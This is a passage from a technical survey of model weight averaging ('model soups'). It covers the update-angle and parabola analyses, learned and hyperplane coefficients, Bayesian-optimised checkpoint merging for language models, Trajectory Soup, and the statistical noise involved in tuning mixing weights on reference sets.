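Wortsman and colleagues tested whether the angle between two models' updates, θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₀, indicates how well the models average, where θ₀ is the pre-trained model. For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the half-and-half blend with the average accuracy of the two models. The blend's advantage was larger for pairs whose angle was closer to 90 degrees. Varying the learning rate or image alterations produced wider angles than varying only the random seed.

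This follows from the parabola model, in which the midpoint's advantage is proportional to the curvature, and the curvature grows with the square of the distance between the models. If both updates have length r and the angle between them is φ, the squared distance is 2r²(1 − cos φ). Widening the angle from 60 to 90 degrees doubles the squared distance, and also the curvature if the loss curves equally in every direction.

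A blend can have a much lower loss than the average of the two models' losses and still be worse than the better model. When the loss between the models follows a parabola, the halfway blend beats both only if their losses differ by less than c/4.

In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) merged all 2,415 possible pairs of 70 CLIP models from the 2022 experiment and used the stricter comparison, against the better model of each pair. Many merged models were worse than that model on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Only pairs with a small angle between their updates produced merged models that were better on both, and not all of those pairs did.

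The two studies seem to give opposite advice, but they differ in three ways:

- Wortsman and colleagues measured gains over the average of the two models, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured gains over the better one.
- The 2022 angle experiment left out models with learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or more. Such models end up far from the pre-trained one and are often less accurate.
- The 2026 study merged models with Model Stock, which pulls the average back towards the pre-trained model when the updates disagree.

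The evidence for alignment is also limited. To show its effect, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues plotted the layer-by-layer similarity of one randomly chosen good pair and one bad pair. They also tested a version of the greedy soup that adds a model only if its update is similar enough to those already in the soup, and it performed about as well as the normal greedy soup. They describe this version as data-free, but it starts from the model with the best ImageNet accuracy, so it still requires scoring the individual models.

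High learning rates are a clearer sign that averaging may fail. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one model of a pair with a learning rate ten times higher than the other's, the error rose along the line between the two models' weights. In a separate test, they averaged the two models at the ends of a range of settings, and the average usually beat every individual model in the range. The exception was a range that began at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, where a high error barrier lay between the two models.

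This explains much of the greedy soup's advantage over the uniform soup. The reference set keeps out models on the other side of a barrier. These models usually have low accuracy, so they come late in the order. It is also important that the models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), soups of separately pre-trained language models scored close to chance on standard benchmarks.

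### Why a soup can match an ensemble

Izmailov and colleagues gave an early explanation of why averaging weights can resemble averaging predictions. If each snapshot's weights lie within a small distance Δ of the average, the snapshots' predictions differ from one another roughly in proportion to Δ, but the averaged network's predictions differ from the ensemble's only in proportion to Δ². In their test, the averaged network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.3% of images, while consecutive snapshots agreed on at most 87.3%.

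The approximation from the first section gives the corresponding result for losses. The soup's loss lies about ½ν(1 − ν)·c below the weighted average of the endpoint losses, and the ensemble's lies about ½ν(1 − ν)·V below it, so the gap between them is about ½ν(1 − ν)·(V − c).

V measures how much the two models disagree. It is the variance, across classes, of the difference between their logits, with each class weighted by the probability the soup gives it. This variance is averaged over all inputs and multiplied by β² if a temperature rescales the logits.

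By the chain rule, the curvature c is approximately V + R, where V is the same quantity as above and R comes from the logits changing nonlinearly along the line between the models. If the logits changed linearly with ν, R would be zero and the soup would equal the ensemble. When R is positive, the nonlinearity improves the predictions in the middle of the line, so the soup does better than the ensemble.

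For example, suppose the endpoint losses are 0.50 and 0.60, c is 0.8 and V is 0.5. At ν = 0.5 the weighted average is 0.55. The soup's loss is 0.55 − 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.45, and the ensemble's is 0.55 − 0.125 × 0.5 ≈ 0.49.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of models, with eleven values of ν per pair, using ImageNet and the five shifted sets. Its accuracy depended on leaving out the highest learning rate and on the temperature β. The predictions were good when they chose β separately for each soup and much worse when they fixed it at 1.

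The formula is more useful for explaining results than for saving work, because a developer has to score blends on the line to find c, and those scores already show how good the soup is.

Ensembling brings a model's predicted probabilities closer to its accuracy, but a soup did not do this in an experiment with 20 models that differed only in their random seeds.

### Learning the coefficients with less memory

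The learned soup needs every model in memory at once, and its gradient computation has to track them all. In *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured a peak of 249 gigabytes for the learned soup of the 72 small CLIP models, compared with 3 gigabytes for the greedy soup. They reduced the learned soup's memory use in two steps.

Their first step rewrites the soup as the plain average θ̄ plus a weighted sum of each model's difference from it:

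θ = θ̄ + α₁(θ₁ − θ̄) + … + αₖ(θₖ − θ̄)

The slope of the loss with respect to αᵢ is then the dot product of θᵢ − θ̄ with the loss gradient at θ. One backward pass through the combined model gives the gradient needed for all 72 slopes, so the gradient computation no longer has to track each model separately.

This form also allows soups that softmax coefficients rule out. The models' shares always add up to one, but a share can be negative or larger than one, so the soup can lie anywhere on the hyperplane through the models, not just between them. With two models, the share of the second is ½ + (α₂ − α₁)/2, so the search covers the whole line through both models, including the parts beyond the endpoints.

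In the second step, the method picks 18 models at random, adjusts their coefficients for a while with the others fixed, then picks another 18. It keeps only the current soup and the 18 models it is adjusting in memory.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Time to build (minutes) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 58 | 3 |
| Learned soup | 80.88 | 125 | 249 |
| Hyperplane | 81.14 | 41 | 43 |
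| Hyperplane, 18 models at a time | 81.20 | 13 | 18 |
| Learned soup, by layer | 81.39 | 128 | 253 |
| Hyperplane, by layer | 81.45 | 48 | 44 |
| Hyperplane, by layer, 18 models at a time | 81.62 | 13 | 19 |

With one coefficient per model, the best hyperplane soup beat the greedy soup by only 0.17 points. Separate coefficients for each layer increased the gap to 0.59 points. The pattern was similar for eight versions of a larger CLIP model on ImageNet, where the greedy soup reached 85.64%, the hyperplane soup 85.70% and the layer-wise hyperplane soup 86.03%.

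Li and colleagues removed the best of the 72 models and rebuilt the soups from the rest. Learned coefficients were more useful with these weaker models.

| Models removed | Greedy soup (%) | Hyperplane, by layer, 18 at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.03 | 81.62 |
| Best 2 | 80.78 | 81.58 |
| Best 22 | 80.08 | 81.44 |
| Best 42 | 79.70 | 81.01 |

A developer could therefore train fewer models. The layer-wise method reached 81% with fewer than 27 models, while the greedy soup needed more than 54. Each fine-tuning run takes about four hours of processor time, so training fewer models saves far more time than making the soup faster.

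### Averaging as optimisation

Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, treat the averaging itself as gradient descent, using the models as data. For each model xᵢ in turn, the objective is half the squared distance ½‖w − xᵢ‖², and its gradient is w − xᵢ. With a step size of 1/i, the update is

w ← w − (1/i)·(w − xᵢ),

which gives the plain average after one pass through the models. SWA's running average is the same calculation. Lee and Ngo then replace plain gradient descent with other optimisers, such as AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and make several passes. The procedure uses only the models' weights, so it needs no reference set.

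The tests on CIFAR-10 used groups of 30 image models whose training data lacked some of the ten classes. The AdamW procedure produces one model rather than an ensemble that combines the outputs of several models.

| Classes missing from each model's data | Best single model (%) | Uniform soup (%) | Greedy soup, best model first (%) | AdamW averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 87.99 | 98.81 | 89.16 | 98.88 |
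| 5 of 10 | 49.65 | 96.64 | 95.19 | 97.09 |
| 7 of 10 | 29.89 | 84.77 | 66.26 | 88.28 |
| 9 of 10 | 10.00 | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.22 |

The uniform soup was far better than any single model, and AdamW averaging beat it by 0.07 to 3.5 points in these four cases. Part of AdamW averaging's lead may come from choosing the optimiser's settings, because Lee and Ngo report the best-performing versions. A developer without data could not tell which settings were best.

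The greedy soup did badly in some cases, falling short by almost ten points when each model lacked one class. Greedy selection probably fails here because it tests models one at a time, so it rejects a model that lowers the score of a small soup even if that model would be useful in an average of 30.

### Does learning the coefficients pay?

The most direct recent test is on graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network of connections, such as products that people buy together. *Enhanced Soups for Graph Neural Networks* (Zuber, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared soups for three architectures on four datasets, with 50 models for each of the 12 combinations. Each group of 50 started from the same random weights rather than from a pre-trained model.

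One baseline is a greedy soup that tries a grid of mixing weights for each new model, so it can add a small share of a weak model or leave the model out. The learned soup, which had separate coefficients for each layer, beat this baseline in seven of the 12 cases, by at most 0.21 points in six of them and by 1.2 points in the seventh. It lost the other five by 0.3 to 5.5 points.

Zuber and colleagues attribute the learned soup's larger shortfalls against the greedy method to the softmax, which can make a coefficient small but never zero. As a bad model's coefficient shrinks, its gradient shrinks too, so the model keeps a small share of the soup. In one of these cases, where the greedy method often kept only the best model, the learned soup reached 65.2% and the greedy method 70.6%.

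The uniform soup performed best in one case, where the 50 models were nearly identical in accuracy. Zuber and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the methods that used the reference set. When all the models are about equally good, a reference set provides little information about how to weight them, and the fitted coefficients mostly reflect noise.

Other recent comparisons are similarly inconclusive. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026) reports that a uniform soup beat a greedy one by 0.13 points in accuracy. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tests four models that plan routes for vehicles, each specialised in a different area. Greedy selection kept only one of them, which had an average error of 17.9 metres, while the uniform soup's error was 21.8 metres. Coefficients learned on scenes from the target region put 70% of the weight on one model,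 but did no better than the fixed default. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that weighting better models more heavily worked better than equal weights when they combined language models to remove chosen knowledge.

Greedy selection needs a large reference set, which is usually not available for tasks with only a few labelled examples per class. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) deals with such tasks, so its method averages all its adapters equally.

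## Blending two checkpoints of one language model

A checkpoint is a complete copy of a network's parameters saved partway through a training run. Developers keep checkpoints to measure progress and to restart after a hardware failure, and a long pre-training run produces dozens of them. Two checkpoints from one run have the same shape and share most of their training, so a developer can blend them without further training or reordering hidden units.

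Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining*, did this with two 7-billion-parameter language models, Baichuan2 and DeepSeek. They name each checkpoint by the number of tokens the model had trained on. The 11 Baichuan2 checkpoints run from 220B to 2420B in steps of 220 billion tokens. Below, ν is the share of the later checkpoint in the blend.

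### Why a blend of neighbours can help

Let u be the total change in the parameters between the earlier checkpoint and the later one. The blend is then θ_A + νu, the earlier checkpoint plus a fraction ν of the training that followed it. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, extend this to any number of checkpoints. If checkpoint j has a share cⱼ in the average, the training that leads up to checkpoint i counts with the weight

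wᵢ = cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₖ.

An equal average of four checkpoints therefore keeps 3/4 of the parameter change from the first interval between them, 1/2 from the second and 1/4 from the third. This resembles steadily lowering the learning rate, which developers usually do at the end of a run so that the model settles. The match is only approximate, because a model trained with a lower learning rate would have passed through different parameters and received different updates.

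Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, measured the validation loss of blends of neighbouring checkpoints from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, saved 500 training steps apart. The loss curve was U-shaped, with its midpoint well below both ends. They explain this by comparing the loss to a river valley. At a high learning rate, training bounces between the steep sides while drifting slowly downstream, so the midpoint between two checkpoints is closer to the valley floor than either of them.

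### Bayesian optimisation of the mixing weight

Liu and colleagues look for the ν between a lower limit α and 1 that gives the highest accuracy, rather than the lowest loss, on a reference set of benchmark questions. One of their benchmarks is C-Eval, a set of Chinese multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. According to *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024), it has 1,346 validation questions and 12,342 test questions. Accuracy on the validation questions changes only in steps of about 0.07 percentage points, so gradient descent has no useful slope to follow.

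Bayesian optimisation represents the unknown curve of scores, f(ν), by a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over curves in which the scores at any set of weights follow a joint normal distribution, and in which weights that lie close together usually have similar scores. Write m for the mean the process assumes before any evaluation and s for its standard deviation. After one blend has scored y, the prediction for another blend is a normal distribution with

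mean m + r(y − m) and variance s²(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation that the process assumes between the two scores. With more scores, matrices of covariances replace r, but the principle is the same. Predictions near a blend that the search has already tried are close to its score and fairly certain, and predictions further away fall back towards m.

Liu and colleagues then use two acquisition functions to choose which blend to try next. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a worse score as zero improvement. The upper confidence bound is the predicted mean plus β standard deviations, so a larger β favours weights whose predicted score is more uncertain.

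Suppose that m is 55%, s is one point, and the halfway blend has scored 56%.

| Candidate ν | Assumed correlation with the score at 0.5 | Predicted accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper bound with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 55.8 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 57.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 55.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 57.1 |

Expected improvement is highest at 0.6, next to the good score. The upper bound is highest at 0.9, because the search has provided almost no information about that region. With β = 1, the upper bound would also be highest at 0.6.

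The full search repeats four steps:

1. Fit the settings of the Gaussian process to the scores so far.
2. Find the ν between α and 1 where the acquisition function is highest.
3. Build that blend and score it on the reference set.
4. Add the result to the record.

The formulas treat every score as exact. This is reasonable for a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, since the same blend gives the same answers each time, but it means the search may pick a blend that scored well on those questions by chance.

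### Which checkpoints blend well

Before running the search, Liu and colleagues merged all 55 pairs of the Baichuan2 checkpoints and scored them on C-Eval. Adjacent checkpoints usually scored higher merged than alone, except for the two earliest pairs. Merging the 1980B and 2200B checkpoints gave 56.65%, about one point higher than the better of the two alone (55.63% for 1980B and 54.98% for 2200B).

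Merges of checkpoints far apart in training performed very poorly. Merging the 220B and 2200B checkpoints gave a score of 25.26%, about what random guessing gives on four-option questions. The 220B checkpoint had learned little by then and scored 23.89% by itself. Merging neighbouring checkpoints also failed this early in training. An equal average of the 220B and 440B checkpoints scored 24.10%, although the 440B checkpoint scored 34.12% by itself.

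The paper describes these mergers as greedy soups, but a greedy soup would have rejected the 220B checkpoint and returned the 2200B one, which scores 54.98%. The figures for the distant pairs therefore probably come from forced averages. The paper also reports 25.26% for the same pair on CMMLU, a second Chinese benchmark, so one of the two numbers may be a copying error, though the collapse itself is not in doubt.

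Merging more than two checkpoints did not help. Merging the 1320B and 1540B checkpoints raised accuracy by 2.14 points over the better one, while merging three checkpoints raised it by 0.84 and merging four by 0.09.

For two pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, the researchers then scored 100 evenly spaced values of ν between 0 and 1. The 1760B checkpoint was much better than the 1540B one, and only 13% of their blends beat it. The 2200B and 2420B checkpoints were about equally good, and 76% of their blends beat the better of the two. For DeepSeek's 1800B and 2000B checkpoints, about 70% of the blends beat the better checkpoint.

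In the parabola model, if the better model's loss is lower by D and the curvature is c, a blend beats the better model when the worse model's share is below 1 − 2D/c. This bound is also the fraction of all mixing weights for which the blend is better, and it reaches zero when D = c/2, the limit from the first section. The same condition holds for accuracy if the accuracy curve is an upside-down parabola.

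| Pair | Winning weights | Implied lead D | Best share of the worse model | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1540B and 1760B | 13% | 0.435c | 6.5% | 0.002c |
| 2200B and 2420B | 76% | 0.12c | 38% | 0.072c |

The largest gain is c/8 times the square of the winning fraction. If the curvature is the same, the largest gain is about 34 times as big for the second pair as for the first. Blending therefore helps little while the model is still improving quickly from one checkpoint to the next.

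Liu and colleagues similarly recommend setting the lower limit α so that the search covers a narrow range near the stronger checkpoint when the two differ a lot, and a wide range when they don't. For the 1760B and 1980B checkpoints, searches with α = 0.5 and α = 0.7 both ended at a weight between 0.87 and 0.89, while α = 0.9 gave noticeably lower accuracy. On a smooth parabola, moving from 0.88 to 0.90 would lose only about 3% of the gain, too little to notice. The accuracy curve is probably jagged at this scale, and the search ended on one of its spikes.

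### What the tuned weight gained

The main experiment used four pairs of checkpoints and four benchmarks: C-Eval, CMMLU, MMLU (questions in English on academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table shows average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

| Pair | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Equal average | Tuned ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2, 1980B and 2200B | 47.15 | 46.13 | 46.37 | 48.13 |
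| Baichuan2, 2200B and 2420B | 45.55 | 46.64 | 46.80 | 48.02 |
| DeepSeek, 1400B and 1600B | 33.08 | 34.05 | 35.37 | 35.97 |
| DeepSeek, 1800B and 2000B | 38.16 | 39.84 | 39.57 | 40.36 |

The tuned blend beat the better checkpoint in all 16 combinations of pair and benchmark, by 0.14 to 3.32 points. It beat the equal average in all but two, both on MMLU. Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that compute weights from data without a search. Fisher averaging gives more influence to parameters that the data determine sharply, and RegMean solves a regression problem for each layer. For every pair, the tuned blend beat both methods on average, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

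The greedy soup came closer, but it's unclear what that baseline was. A greedy soup of two models can only be the better model or the equal average of the two, and nine of the 16 greedy scores match neither.

The scores for the first pair do not fit a smooth curve either. On C-Eval, the 1980B checkpoint scored 55.63%, the 2200B checkpoint 54.98%, their equal average 53.00% and the tuned blend 56.17%. A parabola through the first three scores is lowest near the middle, so no blend on it would score higher than the 1980B checkpoint. Accuracy must therefore peak at a blend near one end, or the tuned blend's score must be partly due to chance. In the pilot, the same pair reached 56.65%, higher than any method in the main experiment.

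The GSM8K results give a rough idea of how much the score of a single checkpoint can vary. The paper lists the 2200B checkpoint at 21.99% in the first pair and 19.64% in the second. If the higher figure is right, the largest gain in the experiment shrinks from 3.32 points to 2.33.

### How much of the gain is noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that when two models answer the same N questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is usually about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy. The error is smaller for similar models because they tend to get the same questions right. If two blends differ in correctness on a fraction d of the questions, the error is about √(d/N). The table applies both formulas to C-Eval with an accuracy of 55%.

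| Question set | Error by the rule (points) | Error if the models differ on 5% of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 12,342 questions | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Validation set, 1,346 questions | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| A quarter of the validation set | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The tuned blends beat the better checkpoint on C-Eval by 0.54, 1.25, 2.39 and 1.46 points. Most of these gains are too large to be explained by the particular test questions used, and chance alone would be unlikely to favour the blend in all 16 comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that blending late checkpoints helps. The evidence that the search finds the right ν is weaker, because the scores it uses are several times noisier than the test scores.

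Two of the paper's experiments support this. In one, Liu and colleagues chose ν for the 2200B and 2420B checkpoints using C-Eval, then tested the blend on the other three benchmarks.

| Test benchmark | Better checkpoint (%) | ν chosen on the same benchmark (%) | ν chosen on C-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | 56.78 | 56.97 | 56.91 |
| MMLU | 53.97 | 54.56 | 55.29 |
| GSM8K | 21.00 | 24.32 | 24.40 |

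The weight ν chosen on C-Eval scored 0.73 points higher on MMLU than the weight chosen on MMLU. A Chinese benchmark should not be better than an English one for choosing how to answer English questions, and the difference is larger than the 0.59 points that tuning on MMLU gained over the better checkpoint. The noise in choosing ν therefore seems to be as large as the effect.

The researchers take the table as a sign that a blending weight carries over well between domains. They report that the absolute differences between the last two columns add up to 1.05, though the printed scores give 0.87. The table shows that one blend can work for all four benchmarks. The averages in the main experiment come from up to four blends per pair, each tuned for one benchmark. Using the C-Eval weight for every benchmark gives a single model with an average of 48.21, slightly above the 48.02 of the separately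 tuned blends.

The other experiment cut the reference set for the same pair.

| Share of the C-Eval validation questions | Accuracy of the chosen blend (%) |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 56.61 |
| 1/2 | 56.08 |
| 3/4 | 55.80 |
| All | 56.23 |

The smallest set gave the best result, and the differences follow no pattern. Liu and colleagues conclude that a few hundred questions are enough to judge a mixing weight. But the result may instead reflect the pair they tested, for which 76% of all weights beat the better checkpoint, so even a badly informed choice would usually have worked. They did not repeat the test on a pair for which few weights do so, such as 1540B and 1760B, where a small reference set would be much more likely to lead to a bad choice.

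### Equal averages of many checkpoints

Later work on pre-training mostly drops the search. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at ByteDance averaged checkpoints of models with up to 200 billion parameters. Early in training, giving later checkpoints more weight worked best. By the end, how they weighted the checkpoints made little difference, and they settled on equal weights.

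The ByteDance team also found that averaging more checkpoints worked better once training was complete, with 15 scoring nearly a point higher than three. This seems to contradict the Baichuan2 result, where two beat four, but the spacing between checkpoints probably explains the difference. The ByteDance team's best interval was about 4 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters (0.7 billion active per token) and about 80 billion tokens for a model with 100 billion. Four Baichuan2 checkpoints span 660 billion tokens, so the oldest is a much weaker model.

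Averaging helps most while the learning rate is high. With a constant learning rate, it raised the 100-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 54.3 to 61.6, though the standard error on so few problems is about four points. Zhou and colleagues found that the advantage of an equal average faded as the learning rate fell. This fits the valley picture, since smaller steps mean less bouncing and less curvature for a blend to benefit from.

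Tian and colleagues therefore kept the learning rate constant and averaged checkpoints instead of lowering the rate at the end of training. They compared the two methods by training a language model with 16.3 billion parameters on another 400 billion tokens, starting from the same checkpoint. The averaged model scored 63.95 over all benchmarks, and the model trained with a falling learning rate scored 62.67. The length of training that the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it.

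A search over ν can still be useful after averaging, but outside the range from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues found that the loss between two successive averages of eight checkpoints no longer dips in the middle but falls all the way to the later average, so the best blend is ν = 1. Their method, Extra-Merge, continues in the same direction in small steps while the validation loss stays below that of the latest average, then selects the best point.

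On Pythia-12B, the mean score on four reasoning benchmarks was 56.88% for the raw checkpoint, 57.07% for an equal average and 57.47% for Extra-Merge. The researchers chose the step using that same mean score, so Extra-Merge's 0.40-point lead over the equal average is probably overstated.

### Trajectory Soup: blending branches of a run

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, apply averaging to mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning in which a model trains on a smaller, high-quality corpus. They found that a single run soon stops improving at this stage and may even get worse. Their remedy is to split the work among several branches:

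1. Start each branch from the same pre-trained checkpoint, with a different data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimiser setting.
2. Drop any branch whose training loss differs from the baseline's by more than 1%.
3. Save a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and rank each branch's checkpoints on validation data.
4. Average the best K checkpoints within each branch equally.
5. Average the resulting models equally across branches.

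To check that the last step could work, the researchers searched for the mixing weight ν. They blended the averaged models of two branches using a grid of mixing weights, measured each blend's loss on a validation corpus, and kept the one with the lowest loss. At each stage of training they compared, this blend had a lower loss than averaging within either branch had reached. The paper doesn't specify the grid or the corpus, and the final recipe doesn't use the values of ν chosen this way.

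The theory behind the recipe splits a model's excess loss into a bias and two kinds of random error. V_intra comes from bouncing within a branch, and V_inter from the path that the branch as a whole happened to take. With N branches, the expected excess loss is

B + V_intra/(N·K_eff) + V_inter/N,

where B is the bias and K_eff is the number of independent checkpoints that the K correlated ones are worth. If V_intra is 0.04, V_inter is 0.02 and K_eff is 4, averaging within one branch leaves 0.03 of random error. Three branches leave 0.01. More checkpoints from a single branch could never bring the error below 0.02.

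The experiments used a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. It had already trained on 30 trillion tokens, and a full branch added 600 billion. The table gives the average accuracy over 41 benchmark configurations, and the average over a different set of 16 after identical fine-tuning.

| Method | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
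| Best average within one branch | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Final checkpoints of three branches, same total tokens | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Trajectory Soup, same total tokens | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Final checkpoints of three full-length branches | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, three full-length branches | 68.96 | 61.52 |

For the same amount of training, the gain over averaging within one branch was 0.17 points. With three full-length branches it was 0.41 points, and with five it was 0.53. On a smaller model with 2 billion parameters, the gain was 0.09 points for the same amount of training and 0.52 with full-length branches.

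Unequal weights did not improve the result. Three preset schemes, which favoured either the better or the weaker checkpoints within each branch, scored between 68.80 and 68.89, compared with 68.96 for equal weights. The choice of checkpoints mattered more, as averaging the last four of each branch instead of the best four lowered the score to 68.35.

Another test amounts to a coarse search for ν between two branches. Huang, Tian and colleagues merged 16 checkpoints and varied the split between the branches from 2 and 14 to 14 and 2, so one branch's share ran from 1/8 to 7/8. Accuracy peaked at an even split. The parabola model predicts this for two equally good models, and the branches were close to that, with averages only 0.21 points apart. Changing the split also changes which checkpoints represent each branch, so the test isn't a clean search along a line.

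The gain from blending two branches was largest when they had moved in nearly perpendicular directions. Across pairs of branches, the correlation between the gain and the cosine of the angle between their directions was −0.80. The gain is relative to the average of the two branches, as in the 2022 soup experiments, but these branches were so close in quality that comparing with the better one would give much the same result.

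The smallest gains are hard to tell from noise. The 0.17-point gain for equal training is smaller than the 0.21-point gap between the best and worst of the three branches. The branch with the best average before fine-tuning was 0.44 points behind another afterwards. The paper used validation accuracy both to rank the checkpoints and to choose how many branches and checkpoints to report, so, as it acknowledges, the selection and the reported scores are not fully independent.

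## When a mixing weight chosen on one sample holds on new data

The mixing weight with the lowest loss on a reference set may not be the best one for new data. The set has a limited number of examples, so chance affects which weight has the lowest loss. A developer may also test so many blends on the set that the chosen one overfits those examples, or the new data may come from a different distribution. A larger reference set reduces the errors from chance and reuse, but not those from distribution shift.

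### How many examples tuning needs

Suppose that the loss on new data is a parabola in ν with curvature c and its lowest point at ν*. The slope at ν* is zero on average, but a slightly larger share of B would still lower the loss on some examples and raise it on others. Let s be the standard deviation of the slope at ν* across examples. The average slope over n reference examples then has a standard deviation of s/√n, and a slope of that size moves the bottom of the parabola by s/(c√n). A blend at distance d from ν* raises the loss by ½cd², so the expected excess loss from tuning is

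½c · s²/(c²n) = s²/(2cn).

An equal blend needs no reference set and has an excess loss of ½c(ν* − ½)². Tuning does better on average when

n > s²/(c²(ν* − ½)²).

For the parabola, ν* = ½ − (L_B − L_A)/c. The curvature c cancels out of this condition, so the break-even size is s²/(L_B − L_A)². The table uses s = 1 and the curvature of 0.8 from the earlier examples.

| Difference in loss between B and A | Best ν | Excess loss of an equal blend | Break-even number of examples |
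|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.100 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.006 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.001 | 625 |
| 0.016 | 0.48 | 0.0002 | about 3,900 |

Tuning the mixing weight starts to help when the reference set is just large enough to show which model is better, because s/√n is also roughly the standard error of the difference between the two models' losses. A developer can estimate s from scores already computed, as the standard deviation across examples of B's loss minus A's. This estimate works if the loss has about the same curvature on every example.

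With 100 examples, the expected excess loss from tuning is 0.006, compared with a gain of 0.056 from the best blend in the earlier example. Tuning on a small sample therefore rarely cancels the benefit of blending, but it may do no better than an equal blend. For two very different models, a handful of examples is enough to avoid a serious mistake in choosing the weight.

Noise matters more when the two models are close together. Halving the distance between them halves s and divides c by four, so s²/(2cn) stays the same while the largest possible gain for two equally good models, c/8, falls to a quarter of its size. This is probably one reason the tuned weights for neighbouring checkpoints of Baichuan2 were so noisy. The formula overstates the error when s/(c√n) is large, because ν must stay between 0 and 1.

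If the labels occur with exactly the probabilities that the blend predicts, s² equals c by a standard identity in statistics. The expected excess loss is then 1/(2n) nats for one mixing weight and k/(2n) for k weights. With n = 1,000 examples, fitting 40 separate weights would raise the expected loss by about 0.02 nats, and fitting 499 would raise it by about 0.25, so extra weights help only if they reduce the loss by more than that.

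*Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports results for merging versions of the language model T5-base that were fine-tuned for different tasks. Choosing the coefficients on 5% of the validation examples came close to the result of using the full set. That result comes from a single run, and the choice of coefficients matters more for these models than for near-identical ones.

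### Why the reported loss is too low

The chosen weight has the lowest reference loss on the line, so its reference loss is on average s²/(2cn) below that at ν*. On new data, the chosen blend's loss is s²/(2cn) above the minimum. The reference loss is therefore about s²/(cn) lower than the loss on new data. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) uses "optimism" for the amount by which a model's accuracy on its fitting data exceeds its accuracy on future data.

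In a parameter market, this would make buyers overpay. With 100 reference examples and the same s and c, the broker would report an average gain of 0.063 for A, while A would receive 0.050. If ν* is exactly 0, the buyer has nothing to gain, but would still see a small positive gain in about half of all samples if the broker searched finely enough.

The separate test set avoids this bias because it is not used to choose ν, although its score can still be wrong by chance.

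A developer with few examples can instead use cross-validation, which splits them into five folds, chooses ν on four, scores the blend on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for scoring. The scores are not independent, because any two of the sets used to choose ν share most of their examples. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, warns that more folds need not provide more evidence. If the errors of any two folds have a correlation of ρ, the average over K folds is only as precise as the average of K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, ten folds are equivalent to about 1.8 independent measurements.

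### Testing many blends on the same set

Other bounds do not depend on the shape of the loss curve. For one model fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the loss on new data exceeds the loss on n reference examples by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. A developer who compares M blends needs the bound to hold for all of them at once, in both directions. Splitting δ equally among the 2M possible failures, a step known as a union bound, gives

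√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)).

For 21 mixing weights and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap between a blend's held-out loss and its expected loss on new data is 0.058 with 1,000 held-out examples and 0.018 with 10,000. The bound covers every candidate, including the winner, so the winner's expected loss on new data exceeds that of the best candidate by at most twice the bound. With 1,000 examples, going from 21 candidates to 1,000 raises the bound only from 0.058 to 0.073, so a fine grid adds little risk. The bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so it applies to error rates but not to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

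The bound requires the developer to fix the list of candidates before seeing any scores. A greedy soup does not meet this condition, because each test depends on earlier results. The developer can instead count every soup the procedure could have produced. Seventy-two models have 2⁷² subsets, so with the roughly 25,000 reference images that Wortsman and colleagues used, the bound is about 3.3 percentage points. Their greedy soup gained 0.65 points over the best single model, which is less than the bound, but the gain is real evidence because they measured it on separate test images.

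*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that a classifier's held-out score is too high if an analyst chose its variables by their correlation with the label on the same held-out data. Neither cross-validation nor resampling fixes this if the analyst uses the same data to choose the variables and score the classifier. The paper's remedy, Thresholdout, compares each training score with the held-out score and reveals a noisy version of the held-out score only when the two differ noticeably.

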